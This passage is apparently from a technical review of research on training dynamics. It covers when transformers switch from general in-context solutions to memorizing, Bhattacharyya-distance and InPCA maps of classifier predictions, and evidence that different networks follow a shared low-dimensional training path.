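Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation in which the delay becomes extremely long. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on loss and complexity. Unlike in Carroll and colleagues' formula, the evidence from training accumulates more slowly than the number of steps. They fitted three parameters to the outputs of 11 runs, and the model predicted the transformers' outputs in linear regression with an average *R*² of 0.97. The switch to memorizing comes at step

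$$N^* = \left(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where *C* is the complexity penalty for memorizing and α and γ are fitted constants. If α were 0.5, halving the loss gap would make the switch take four times as long. As the two predictors become almost identical, the time approaches infinity. In a simpler task, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers trained on many urns were still drifting slowly toward memorizing.

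In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. When *K* was above a first threshold but below a second, *K*₂, the network found a general solution and later switched to memorizing. The time between these events grew roughly as 1/(*K*₂ − *K*)², so halving the distance to *K*₂ roughly quadrupled the time. They hypothesize that above *K*₂ the network never switches, because it cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains. This would be hard to distinguish from a very slow switch, even in long experiments.

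### Ridge regression as unfinished memorizing

These explanations treat the general and memorizing solutions as competitors. So does *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, in which in-context learning is replaced by a hybrid strategy that also relies on information stored in the weights. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that the two solutions may not compete in linear regression, because the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one.

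They studied kernel regression, which combines fixed features and cannot develop new internal structures. They wrote the memorizing predictor as a sum of polynomial terms and showed that kernel regression learns the simplest terms first. It starts with the average of the training tasks, then learns a degree-three term that compares the new input with each earlier input and weights the earlier outputs accordingly. With a long enough sequence, this is close to ridge regression. The remaining terms depend on finer details of the task list, and learning them turns the general solution into the memorizing one. A network that is learning only to memorize would therefore pass near ridge regression before it memorizes.

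The later terms are small if the task list closely resembles a bell curve, even if the list is short. Turnbull and Simon trained a fixed-feature model on just four tasks, chosen to have an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. It did nearly as well as possible on new tasks and showed no sign of memorizing after a billion samples.

They then trained 12-layer transformers, which can develop new features, on lists of 256 tasks. When they adjusted the list to remove its kurtosis, a statistic related to how heavy a distribution's tails are, the transformer kept the general solution throughout training. When they reduced the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value, the transformer started memorizing later than normal. The number of tasks was the same each time, so it does not alone determine when a network memorizes. The explanation based on loss and complexity could still hold, because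 Turnbull and Simon did not measure the LLC, which might also depend on the list's kurtosis.

A joint PCA plot could show the same bend under either explanation. Turnbull and Simon instead tracked how much of each polynomial term their fixed-feature models had learned. Error on new tasks was lowest when the models had fully learned the degree-three term, and it rose as they began to learn the next terms.

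## Measuring distance and progress between predictions

Straight-line distance works well for comparing the plain numbers that Carroll and colleagues' transformers predicted, but it can be misleading for the probabilities that classifiers output. If a classifier goes from 99% to 99.99% sure of an answer, its predicted chance of error falls from 1% to 0.01%. Yet the straight-line distance between those two predictions is slightly smaller than the distance between 50% and 51%. Mao and colleagues therefore compared image classifiers using a distance designed for probabilities, and used it to measure progress and plot training paths.

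### One distribution over all labelings

A labeling assigns one class to every image in a dataset, so *N* images and *C* classes have $C^N$ possible labelings. A classifier with weights *w* gives each labeling a probability, the product of its predictions for the separate images:

$$P_w(y_1, \ldots, y_N) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_w^n(y_n)$$

Suppose there are two images and two classes, and the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the first image and 0.6 on the second. The correct labeling then has probability 0.54, and the other three have 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04. For 50,000 images in ten classes there are $10^{50{,}000}$ labelings, but nobody has to list them because the 50,000 separate predictions determine all their probabilities.

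Two distributions serve as reference points. "Ignorance" gives each of the *C* classes a probability of 1/*C* for every image. "Truth" gives the correct class of every image a probability of 1. Untrained networks usually start near ignorance, but Mao and colleagues found that a standard version of ResNet-50 did not. Its distance from ignorance was up to 91% of the distance between ignorance and truth, because its normalization layers started with unsuitable default values.

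### The Bhattacharyya distance

The overlap between two predictions *p* and *q* for one image is $\sum_c \sqrt{p(c)\,q(c)}$. It is 1 if the predictions are identical and 0 if they have no class in common. The Bhattacharyya distance per sample takes the negative logarithm of each image's overlap and averages over the images:

$$d_B(P_u, P_v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

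For one image with two classes, ignorance is the prediction (0.5, 0.5) and truth is (1, 0). Their overlap is √0.5 = 0.707, so the distance between them is log(2)/2 = 0.347. The cross-entropy loss of uniform guessing is log 2 = 0.693. The distance to the truth is always half the loss, because the overlap with the truth is the square root of the probability of the true class.

The logarithm matters because the overlap between two models is the product of their overlaps on individual images, so it shrinks toward zero as images are added. The Hellinger distance, 2(1 − overlap), then approaches its maximum of 2 for almost any pair of models. The table compares a similar pair, whose overlap is 0.99 on every image, with a less similar pair, whose overlap is 0.90 on every image.

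| Images | Hellinger, similar pair | Hellinger, less similar pair | Bhattacharyya, similar pair | Bhattacharyya, less similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 1.268 | 2.000 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.010 | 0.105 |

Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, derived the logarithm from this problem. If more data make all models look equally different, they reasoned, less data should help. They considered *r* independent copies of the data, divided the squared distance by *r*, and let *r* shrink to zero. For an overlap *x*, the result is

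$$\lim_{r \to 0} \frac{8(1 - x^r)}{r} = -8\log x$$

which is eight times the Bhattacharyya distance for a single image.

The Bhattacharyya distance does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly is never longer than going through a third point. In the two-class example, the truth and a model that is certain of the wrong class are each 0.347 from ignorance but infinitely far from each other. This violation is useful because ordinary distances confine all distributions to a sphere of limited size, as Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding*. Models that barely overlap are then all about equally far apart, so an accurate picture of *M* of them needs about *M* − 1 dimensions. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*,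 suspect that violating the triangle inequality is necessary for finding low-dimensional structure, but say they do not know why.

### The geodesic and progress

The square roots of an image's class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle. The geodesic, or shortest path, from ignorance to truth follows such an arc for every image at the same time. Its point at fraction α of the way has the probabilities

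$$\sqrt{p^{\alpha}} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_0} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_*}$$

where θ is the angle between ignorance and truth. This angle is 45° for two classes and about 72° for ten.

Suppose a model predicts (0.75, 0.25) when the first class is correct. The square root of 0.75 is 0.866, the cosine of 30°, so the prediction is 30° from the truth. The uniform prediction (0.5, 0.5) is 45° from the truth, so the model has covered 15 of the 45 degrees and its progress is 1/3. Its cross-entropy loss has fallen by 58% over the same interval, so progress and loss are on different scales.

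Every model on the geodesic has learned all the images equally well, and beyond ignorance it makes no errors. Real networks leave this path, perhaps because they learn easy images before confusing ones. Mao and colleagues define the progress of any model as the position of the closest point on the geodesic, measuring closeness by the average angle over all images:

$$s_w = \underset{\alpha \in [0,1]}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_w^n(c)\,p^{n,\alpha}(c)}$$

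An estimate that takes the shortest path to the true distribution does not necessarily get there with the least data. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, gave language models numbers drawn from an unknown distribution and tracked their estimates of it as the list grew. They also ran a simple histogram method on the same kind of data. The histogram method followed the geodesic (the shortest path) from its initial estimate to the true distribution, but needed more data than the language models to get close.

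### A model that scores 1 without learning everything

Averaging the angles has an awkward consequence. With two classes, all predictions lie on one quarter-circle, so the angle between two of them is just the difference between their positions. The number with the smallest average difference from a set of values is the median of the set. Progress is therefore the median of the progress values for the separate images. (If the median is negative, because the model leans toward the wrong class on most images, progress is 0.)

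| Probability of the true class on three images | Progress | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.288 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.462 |

The first model has fully learned two images and nothing about the third, but it has the same progress as the truth. Its average angle is 15° to the truth and 20° to the point two-thirds of the way along the geodesic. If the definition used squared angles, progress would be the mean of the three values, 2/3. Under the printed definition, if a network learned a large set of two-class images one at a time, its progress would stay at 0 until it had learned half of them, then jump to 1.

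Confident mistakes can also leave progress at 1. Mao and colleagues show that a model that is completely certain of every answer has a progress of 1 if its error rate is below 1 − 1/√*C*, which is 68% for ten classes. Setting the slope of the average angle to zero at α = 1 gives the exact limit, which is slightly higher at √(*C* − 1)/(1 + √(*C* − 1)), or 50% for two classes and 75% for ten. A completely certain ten-class model could therefore have a progress of 1 while misclassifying two images in three and having an infinite loss.

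In the networks Mao and colleagues trained, progress correlated strongly with error, with an *R*² of 0.95 on training images and 0.88 on test images. But some convolutional networks reached zero training error with a progress below 1, and some models had very high progress on test images despite their errors.

No single number shows how learning is spread over the images. A few confident mistakes can dominate the average loss, and progress can be unaffected by almost half of the images. It helps to report the model's distance from the geodesic as well. In the table, this distance is 0° for the model that partly learned all three images and 15° for the model with progress 1.

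### Comparing runs at equal progress

Suppose one run gives the true class of a single image probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at three successive checkpoints, while another gives 0.5, 1 and 1. Both runs follow the geodesic, but the second moves along it faster. Comparing them checkpoint by checkpoint would give a distance of 0.144 at the second checkpoint, which could be mistaken for a sign that they learned differently.

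Mao and colleagues remove the difference in speed by using progress as the clock. They calculate each checkpoint's progress, fill the gaps between checkpoints with short geodesics, and compare the two runs at equal progress:

$$T(u, v) = \int_0^1 d_B\big(P_u^{(s)},\, P_v^{(s)}\big)\,ds$$

$T(u, v)$ is the distance between runs *u* and *v*, and $P_u^{(s)}$ is the point on run *u* with progress *s*. The distance between the two example runs is now zero, so any difference in speed has to be measured separately.

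This clock has the same weakness as progress. If a run's progress jumped from 0 to 1 between two checkpoints, the integral would cover only the interval between them and ignore the rest of training. Such a jump is unlikely because real networks learn many images gradually and at the same time, but a large difference in progress between neighboring checkpoints is a warning sign.

Measuring a path's length can reveal detours that comparing its endpoints would miss. Ramesh and colleagues computed the length by adding up the square roots of the Bhattacharyya distances between closely spaced points on the path. They found that a form of meta-learning, which trains a network on a long series of small tasks, took a path about 40 times as long as ordinary supervised training but ended at a similar model.

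### Drawing the map with InPCA

Intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which Quinn and colleagues introduced, turns a table of distances into a map. For *m* models, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the Bhattacharyya distance between every pair of models and put the results in an *m* × *m* matrix *D*.
2. Double-center the matrix: subtract the average of each row and of each column, add back the overall average, and multiply by −1/2. In matrix form, *W* = −*LDL*/2, where *L* is the identity matrix minus 1/*m* in every entry.
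3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, $W = U\Lambda U^\top$, and sort them by the absolute size of the eigenvalues.
4. Give model *u* the coordinate $X_{uk} = \sqrt{|\Lambda_k|}\,U_{uk}$ on axis *k*.

If *D* held squared straight-line distances, step 2 would produce the dot products between the centered points, and the result would be ordinary PCA. Because Bhattacharyya distances can violate the triangle inequality, some eigenvalues may be negative. Differences along those axes count against the distance:

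$$d_B(P_u, P_v) = \sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\Lambda_k)\,(X_{uk} - X_{vk})^2$$

This equation is exact when all *m* axes are included. Axes with negative eigenvalues reduce distance, as time does in the geometry of special relativity, so they are called "time-like" and the others "space-like". A space with time-like axes is called a Minkowski space, after that geometry.

Three coins that land heads 90%, 50% and 10% of the time show why a negative axis is necessary. The fair coin is 0.112 from each of the others, but the two biased coins are 0.511 apart. If these distances were ordinary squared lengths, the coins would form a triangle with sides of 0.334, 0.334 and 0.715, which is impossible because the two short sides add up to only 0.668. InPCA places the coins at 0.357, 0 and −0.357 on a space-like axis, and puts the fair coin 0.127 away from the other two on a time-like axis, where squared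 separations are subtracted. The squared distance from the fair coin to either biased coin is then 0.357² − 0.127² = 0.112.

Time-like axes make plots easy to misread, because two points can look far apart even when the distance between them is zero. In one of Mao and colleagues' plots, some well-trained models appeared more than 4 units from the truth, although their Bhattacharyya distance from it was below 0.2.

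### Explained stress

A plot can show only a few of the *m* axes. Explained stress measures how much of the centered distance matrix the first *k* axes preserve:

$$\chi_k = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\Lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \Lambda_i^2}}$$

The eigenvalues for the coins are 0.2554 and −0.0108, so the first axis alone has an explained stress of 96%.

Explained stress is computed from squared eigenvalues, while explained variance uses the eigenvalues themselves, so the two percentages are not comparable. For a long random walk, whose *k*th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/*k*², the first three components have an explained variance of 83% but an explained stress of 92%.

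InPCA can produce the same smooth waves as PCA. If a network's predictions on two-class images change from 50/50 to certain and correct, one image at a time, checkpoints *s* and *t* differ on |*s* − *t*| images, and their Bhattacharyya distance is 0.347|*s* − *t*|/*N*. The squared distances in a random walk are also proportional to |*s* − *t*|, so the InPCA map of this network is identical to the PCA map of a random walk except for scale. A smooth arch and a high explained stress are therefore no better evidence of stages under InPCA than under PCA.

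Mao and colleagues also measured how well a map preserves the pairwise distances before centering. This score can differ considerably from the explained stress. For predictions on test images, three axes gave an explained stress of 63%, while in an analysis of a subset of the networks, ten axes preserved only 56% of the pairwise distances.

### PCA, t-SNE and other maps

Quinn and colleagues showed that the distance they defined reduces to the squared straight-line distance between predictions, divided by the variance of the errors, when models predict numbers with normally distributed errors of fixed variance. InPCA and PCA then give the same map, so PCA was a suitable choice for the regression transformers.

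PCA and InPCA can disagree for classifiers. In Bhattacharyya distance, the change from 99% to 99.99% certainty is about 80 times as large as the change from 50% to 51%, but the two changes are almost equal in the Euclidean distance that PCA uses. When Mao and colleagues applied both methods to the same image classifiers, three PCA components explained 91% of the variance, while three InPCA axes had an explained stress of 76%. But the PCA picture was less accurate, because it placed the geodesic close to training paths that were far from it and hid small differences between models near the end of training.

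Kishino and colleagues note that t-SNE in two dimensions can make a continuous training path appear to jump. Unlike t-SNE and UMAP, InPCA has no neighborhood setting and always gives the same map for the same distances, but the researcher still chooses the models, the probe inputs and the distance. Teoh and colleagues' alternative distance, the symmetrized Kullback-Leibler divergence, puts the truth infinitely far away, which stretches out the last part of training.

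Language models could generate far too many texts to list, so Kishino and colleagues instead compare the models' log-probabilities on a fixed set of texts. They subtract each model's average over the texts and each text's average over the models. Half the mean squared difference between two models' centered values approximates their Kullback-Leibler divergence. These mean squared differences are ordinary squared distances, so no eigenvalue is negative. But if one model's log-probabilities are lower than another's by the same amount on every text, the two models are mapped to the same point.

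### Adding a model to an existing map

A new model does not require a new map. The researcher calculates its distance to each of the *m* original models and centers these distances with the original averages. If $W_{wu}$ is the centered value for new model *w* and original model *u*, the new coordinate on axis *k* is

$$X_{wk} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\Lambda_k)}{\sqrt{|\Lambda_k|}}\sum_u W_{wu}\,U_{uk}$$

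A coin that lands heads 75% of the time would be at 0.189 on the first axis of the coin map, about halfway between the fair coin and the 90% coin. The same procedure can reduce computation for large maps. Computing every pairwise distance among 150,000 models would take more than 11 billion calculations, but a researcher could fit the axes to a few thousand models and then add the rest.

A map's axes cannot show a difference that was absent among the models used to fit it, so a model added later may appear close to models it does not resemble. Comparing distances on the map with the actual distances reveals this. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) made this check in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, where they fitted a map to linear networks only and then added nonlinear ones. The explained stress for all the networks together was close to that of a map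 fitted to all of them, but it was lower for the nonlinear networks alone.

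## The low-dimensional manifold shared by different image classifiers

Mao and colleagues developed these measurements to compare how very different networks learn the same images. In 2023, they reported that the predictions of thousands of classifiers throughout training lie close to a single surface with few dimensions. They called this surface a manifold, which in mathematics means a space that looks flat up close, such as a smooth curve or the surface of a ball.

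### The two experiments

The main experiment used six networks and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Four were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and two of these were residual networks (ResNets), which have shortcuts between layers. The last was a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention.

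| Network | Weights | Median training error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.8 million | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.4 million | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.6 million | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Small ResNet | 0.3 million | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| Large ResNet | 43.9 million | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| ViT | 9.5 million | 0.3% | 32.7% |

Mao and colleagues trained each network with three optimizers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with Nesterov momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They also varied the batch size, the weight decay, the random seed (ten values) and whether they augmented the training images by flipping and cropping. Of 3,120 configurations, they excluded 824 whose training failed, leaving 2,296 runs. Saving about 70 checkpoints per run gave 151,407 models.

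A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, used 792 models from 13 runs: five of ResNet-18, five of the larger ResNet-50 and three of a ViT. The ResNets used SGD with Nesterov acceleration and the ViT used a variant of Adam, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer.

### How much three axes explain

Mao and colleagues mapped the models with InPCA and measured the explained stress of the leading axes.

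| Predictions | 3 axes | 50 axes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

These are very few axes for a space of 450,000 dimensions. However, a high explained stress alone means little, since three axes would reach 92% for a single long random walk. The result is more impressive for many runs, because independent random walks go off in unrelated directions. For 2,296 random walks with a common starting point, the first three axes would have an explained stress below 0.1%. The classifiers must therefore have moved in similar directions.

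But the runs could have a high explained stress just because they start and end at the same points. Suppose 2,296 runs follow parallel straight lines, each as long as the distance from ignorance (uniform guessing) to the truth, which is 1.15 for ten classes. Each line is shifted sideways in its own direction, so that any two runs are 0.1 apart at equal progress. The first axis then has an explained stress of 99%, although it accounts for only 66% of the variance and none of the differences between runs. Because the eigenvalues are squared, thousands of small, unrelated differences barely affect the explained stress.

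The percentages are thus good evidence that the runs share an overall movement, but they are of little use for judging how closely the runs agree. The distances between runs are more informative about that.

### What the runs have in common

Mao and colleagues clustered the runs by their distance at equal progress. The convolutional networks formed one group, and the fully connected networks and ViTs formed another. Within each group, models at equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average, or 9% of the distance from ignorance to truth. This comparison included only networks that reached zero training error.

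Runs that differed only in their random seed were also close together. At most levels of progress, the median distance between a model and the average over its configuration's ten seeds was about 0.05. Small Bhattacharyya distances behave like squared lengths, so two runs that differ from their average in unrelated ways would be about 0.1 apart. Two seeds of one configuration may therefore differ about as much as the seed-averaged paths of two configurations in the same group.

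The runs differed more on test images than on training images. Among models with a training error of 10% or less, the final models were at most 0.02 from the truth on the training images but up to 0.58 from it on the test images. Networks of the same architecture still tended to make the same mistakes. The fully connected networks and ViTs each followed two distinct paths on the test images, one when trained with augmentation and one when trained without it.

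The networks' predictions on the training images are closely related to their predictions on the test images. Mao and colleagues fitted ten InPCA axes to some of the networks' training predictions and placed the test predictions on them. These axes preserved 52% of the distances between the networks' test predictions, compared with 56% for axes fitted to the test predictions. Networks that differed on the training images therefore usually differed in a similar way on the test images.

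The similarity does not extend to the weights, which Mao and colleagues found to share no small linear subspace across seeds.

### Architecture, optimizer and size

Mao and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the distance between two runs' training paths from the runs' settings. Architecture was the most important setting, followed by batch size and optimizer. Among the convolutional networks, runs with Adam resembled each other more than runs with either form of SGD did. Weight decay made little difference to the paths of any architecture.

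This ranking depends on the range of settings tested. The six architectures are very different, but for each optimizer, Mao and colleagues kept the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size fixed, which limits how much the noise in the updates can vary. They also compared runs at equal progress, which removes differences in speed, one of the main effects of an optimizer. The results therefore show that these optimizers led to similar predictions during training, but not that the choice of optimizer hardly matters.

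Network size mainly affected how quickly training progressed. The Large ResNet has almost 150 times as many weights as the Small ResNet, but the two followed similar paths on the training images, with the larger network further along after the same number of updates. The same was true of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues suggest that better training methods might let small networks match the test error of large ones.

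The experiment did not test that possibility. The small network's median test error was 17.6%, compared with 9.6% for the large one, so the small network had not simply reached the same place later. Progress also slightly overstates the large network's lead, because the Large ResNet had unusually high progress compared with other networks at the same low error rates.

None of the networks followed the geodesic, the shortest path from ignorance to truth. Their training paths were close to it at the beginning and end but far from it in between, though AllCNN's came closest. The geodesic also fits well in the leading InPCA axes. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary gradient descent is not the source of the low dimensionality, because it does not follow the geodesic. This is weak evidence, because a single smooth curve with the same endpoints as the training paths is likely to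 fit well in those axes whatever the source of the low dimensionality.

### Models away from the main path

Some models lay far from the rest. Mao and colleagues examined those at a distance of more than 2 from the truth, which corresponds to a cross-entropy loss above 4. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 2.3, so these models were confidently wrong about many images.

About 1,500 of the stray models near ignorance had an error rate of 90%, the same as guessing. They came from 370 runs, or 16% of the total, and 145 of those runs produced over 85% of them. More than half of these stray networks eventually reached zero training error, so leaving the main path early did not prevent a network from learning.

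The cause of straying seems to depend on the stage of training. Early on, the stray models came mainly from the two forms of SGD with large batches, which produced about 35% of all stray models. Later, they came mainly from Adam, which produced about 55%. No AllCNN run strayed this far.

The main path therefore describes most of the successful runs, but not all possible runs. The map also leaves out 824 configurations, or 26% of the original set. Large ResNets and ViTs failed more often than the other networks, so they are underrepresented in the remaining runs.

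### A simple explanation

Mao and colleagues explain the low dimension by what the runs have in common:

1. They start near ignorance, because standard starting weights give nearly uniform predictions.
2. They end near the truth, if they fit the training images.
3. They set off in similar directions, because they learn the same easy images first.
4. They approach the truth from similar directions, because they learn the same hard images last.

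The line from ignorance to truth provides one dimension, and the directions at the start and end of training provide two more. If the paths between them are smooth, three dimensions should capture most of the movement.

The second premise almost has to hold for training images, because every network with a very low loss ends near the truth. It fails for test images, where the networks end in different places, and the explained stress of three axes is correspondingly lower, at 63%.

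The third and fourth premises, if correct, are the real discoveries, because a ViT and a ResNet could both succeed while learning images in different orders. Mao and colleagues cite Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), who found that networks tend to learn to classify the images in real datasets in the same order.

Training paths can be low-dimensional without a shared learning order. Suppose the 50,000 images fall into three groups, and all the images in a group improve together, with the remaining probability always split equally among the wrong classes. Every model's predictions then depend on only three numbers, so three principal components reproduce every path exactly, even if networks learn the groups in different orders. The shared order matters because it makes the paths similar.

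### A map built from four points

Mao and colleagues tested their explanation by building an InPCA map from four points, which give at most three axes: ignorance, the truth, an average of models at an early level of progress, and an average of models at a late one. They then placed the original models on this map.

In the first test, the researchers used AllCNN runs with three optimizers and ten seeds, and averaged the models at progress of about 0.3 and 0.7. The four-point map preserved the distances between models about as well as a map fitted to all the models. They repeated the test with all six architectures, leaving out models at a distance of more than 2 from the truth and averaging at progress of 0.2 and 0.8. After rotation, the new map closely matched the original, and it preserved distances about as well as the original's first eight axes.

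This is strong evidence that the main structure is a simple curve with shared ends. It does not show why the curve has that shape, because the two averages come from the trained models and would reflect a common path whatever its cause. Testing the role of easy and hard images would require changing their difficulty and checking whether the path changed as predicted.

### Starting somewhere else

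Mao and colleagues tested the first premise by starting networks far from ignorance. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels in three ways and trained AllCNN networks to fit them. These training paths were also low-dimensional, so a path can be low-dimensional even when the labels contain no learnable pattern. They then trained the same networks on the correct labels, using ten sets of starting weights.

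The networks started from confident wrong answers and partly returned to uniform guessing before learning the correct labels. They did not follow the geodesic between the wrong answer and the right one, where a model at the halfway point splits its probability between those two classes. A network on that geodesic would always be at least 0.83 from ignorance, the point of uniform guessing, but the real networks' minimum distances from ignorance were 0.1 to 0.5.

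Most of the networks came within 0.15 of the normal training path by the time their progress was about 0.27, which usually took no more than three passes through the data. The first three axes explained more than 87% of the stress. On test images, though, the networks later left the normal path and finished with higher errors.

A shared starting point therefore helps but is not essential, at least for this network. The experiment used only one architecture and optimizer, so it does not show whether other networks would also rejoin the path.

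### Even and uneven data

Another possible cause is the data. In photographs, neighboring pixels are usually similar, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The eigenvalues of the data's correlation matrix, which measure the variation along each pattern, span many orders of magnitude. Mao and colleagues call such data "sloppy", a term from systems biology, where the predictions of models with many unknown constants often depend strongly on only a few combinations of those constants.

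An experiment compared sloppy and even data in an artificial task with 200 input variables, five classes and labels from a random network. The largest eigenvalue was 1.2 times the smallest in the even data and about 10⁴³ times the smallest in the sloppy data.

The training paths were low-dimensional for both kinds of data. In the main text, the top ten axes have an explained stress of 87% for networks that started near ignorance and 85% for those that started from ten different, very confident predictions. The appendix gives 99% for the networks that started near ignorance, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paths can therefore be low-dimensional without sloppy data. Sloppy data slightly lowered the explained stress for networks that started near ignorance, but when the starting points were far apart, the paths merged sooner on sloppy data.

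### What linear models explain

In 2025, Mao and colleagues used linear regression to explain these effects. For a linear model, they could calculate the whole path of the prediction errors. If λᵢ is the *i*th eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix and α is the learning rate, the error along the corresponding direction after *t* steps is

$$e_i(t) = (1-\alpha\lambda_i)^t\,e_i(0)$$

With α = 0.5, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its initial value in a direction with λ = 1, but only to 60% in a direction with λ = 0.1. The data therefore determine the order in which a linear model learns these directions.

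If all the eigenvalues are equal, every error shrinks at the same rate and each run moves in a straight line. Runs that start close together follow nearly the same line, so their trajectories can look one-dimensional even though the eigenvalues are equal. If the runs start far apart, they follow different lines that meet only at the truth, and representing them together takes many dimensions.

Uneven eigenvalues add dimensions because the model learns some directions before others, which makes each path curve. But they also reduce dimensions by confining most of the initial differences between runs to a few directions, where training removes them quickly. This fits the artificial experiment, in which sloppy data helped mainly when the starting points were different.

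Mao and colleagues identified three quantities that control the dimension of the training paths: how steeply the data's eigenvalues fall, the size of the true weights relative to the initial ones, and how long training lasts. When the true weights were at least nine times larger than the initial ones, fewer than three components could capture 95% of the variance over a wide range of conditions. When the initial weights were large and the eigenvalues were nearly equal, the paths were high-dimensional however long training lasted.

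They argue that the low dimension comes from the task, not from a limit on what deep networks can represent, since these networks can fit even random labels. They also trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, and their predictions moved through a region similar to the deep networks'. This supports their argument because the similarity cannot depend on anything unique to deep networks.

The theory explains why each architecture's path is low-dimensional better than it explains why different architectures share a path. It treats each architecture as a fixed kernel, a measure of how much learning one input changes the prediction for another. The theory's upper limit on the eigenvalues falls about *M* times more slowly for a mixture of *M* kernels than for one. This limit is loose, but it allows six architectures to need about six times as many dimensions as one.

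The 2025 paper also cites the 2023 experiments as evidence that networks with very unusual starting points do not have low-dimensional paths. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results for such networks, where three axes explained 87% of the stress on CIFAR-10 and ten explained 85% on artificial data.

### Is it really a manifold?

InPCA finds straight axes and does not directly measure the dimension of a surface. A few axes can fit a set of points well even if the points do not form a smooth surface. The number of axes needed can also differ greatly from the surface's dimension, as in the earlier example of a network with one weight whose outputs needed ten principal components.

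Mao and colleagues also use the more precise term "hyper-ribbon". A ribbon is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. A hyper-ribbon continues this pattern through many dimensions, each narrower than the last by a roughly constant factor. It has no definite number of dimensions, which fits the gradual rise in explained stress from 76% with three axes to 98% with 50.

In the artificial experiment, Mao and colleagues examined 200 models at the start of training and again after 0.5% of it. Neither set was low-dimensional, although the full training paths were. The few leading axes therefore describe the direction in which the runs travel together, but the differences between runs at a given point in training can need many more axes.

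Kishino and colleagues used a different definition of dimension and obtained a value of about 10 for the late training paths of the Pythia language models. They treated the path as a type of random motion and estimated its dimension from how slowly the models moved away from an earlier checkpoint. An ordinary random walk has a dimension of 2 under this definition. Dimension in this sense measures how rough and folded a path is, so it cannot be compared with the number of InPCA axes.

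### Tests on language models

Language models meet some of the explanation's premises but not others. They start near uniform guessing and seem to learn in a similar order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In every model, the predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and later of longer sequences.

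For the closest comparison, Michaelov and colleagues trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. From step 80 until training ended at step 4,000, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to the test words correlated at 0.93 or higher. Word frequency, the frequency of short sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation between words at a single checkpoint, which is not comparable with the explained variance of a training path.

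*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also finds that language models acquire skills in a consistent order. It predicts the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. The accuracy of these predictions varies, with an *R*² of only 0.51 for a task that combines English-to-French translation with capital letters.

Some evidence suggests that larger language models also follow the same path as smaller ones, but faster. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tracks how many facts Pythia models have learned at each checkpoint. The gap between the curves for the models with 70 million and 160 million weights is 0.413 at equal training steps, but only 0.130 at equal loss on unseen text. As with image classifiers, most of the apparent difference was in speed, though this is only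 one pair of sizes.

Similar training-loss curves are much weaker evidence that models learn in the same way. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that the difference in text between one batch and the next changes the loss about 50 times more than the update between them does. Models trained on the same batches therefore have the same bumps in their loss curves, even if they learn differently. A fixed set of probe inputs, such as the images Mao and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

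The clearest evidence against a single shared path comes from training runs that differ only in their random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions of such runs, using Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. The divergence changed little until step 16, then fell until step 256 as the models all learned word frequencies. It rose sharply from step 256 to step 2,000, even though every model was still improving. After that, it slowly fell again for the larger models, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

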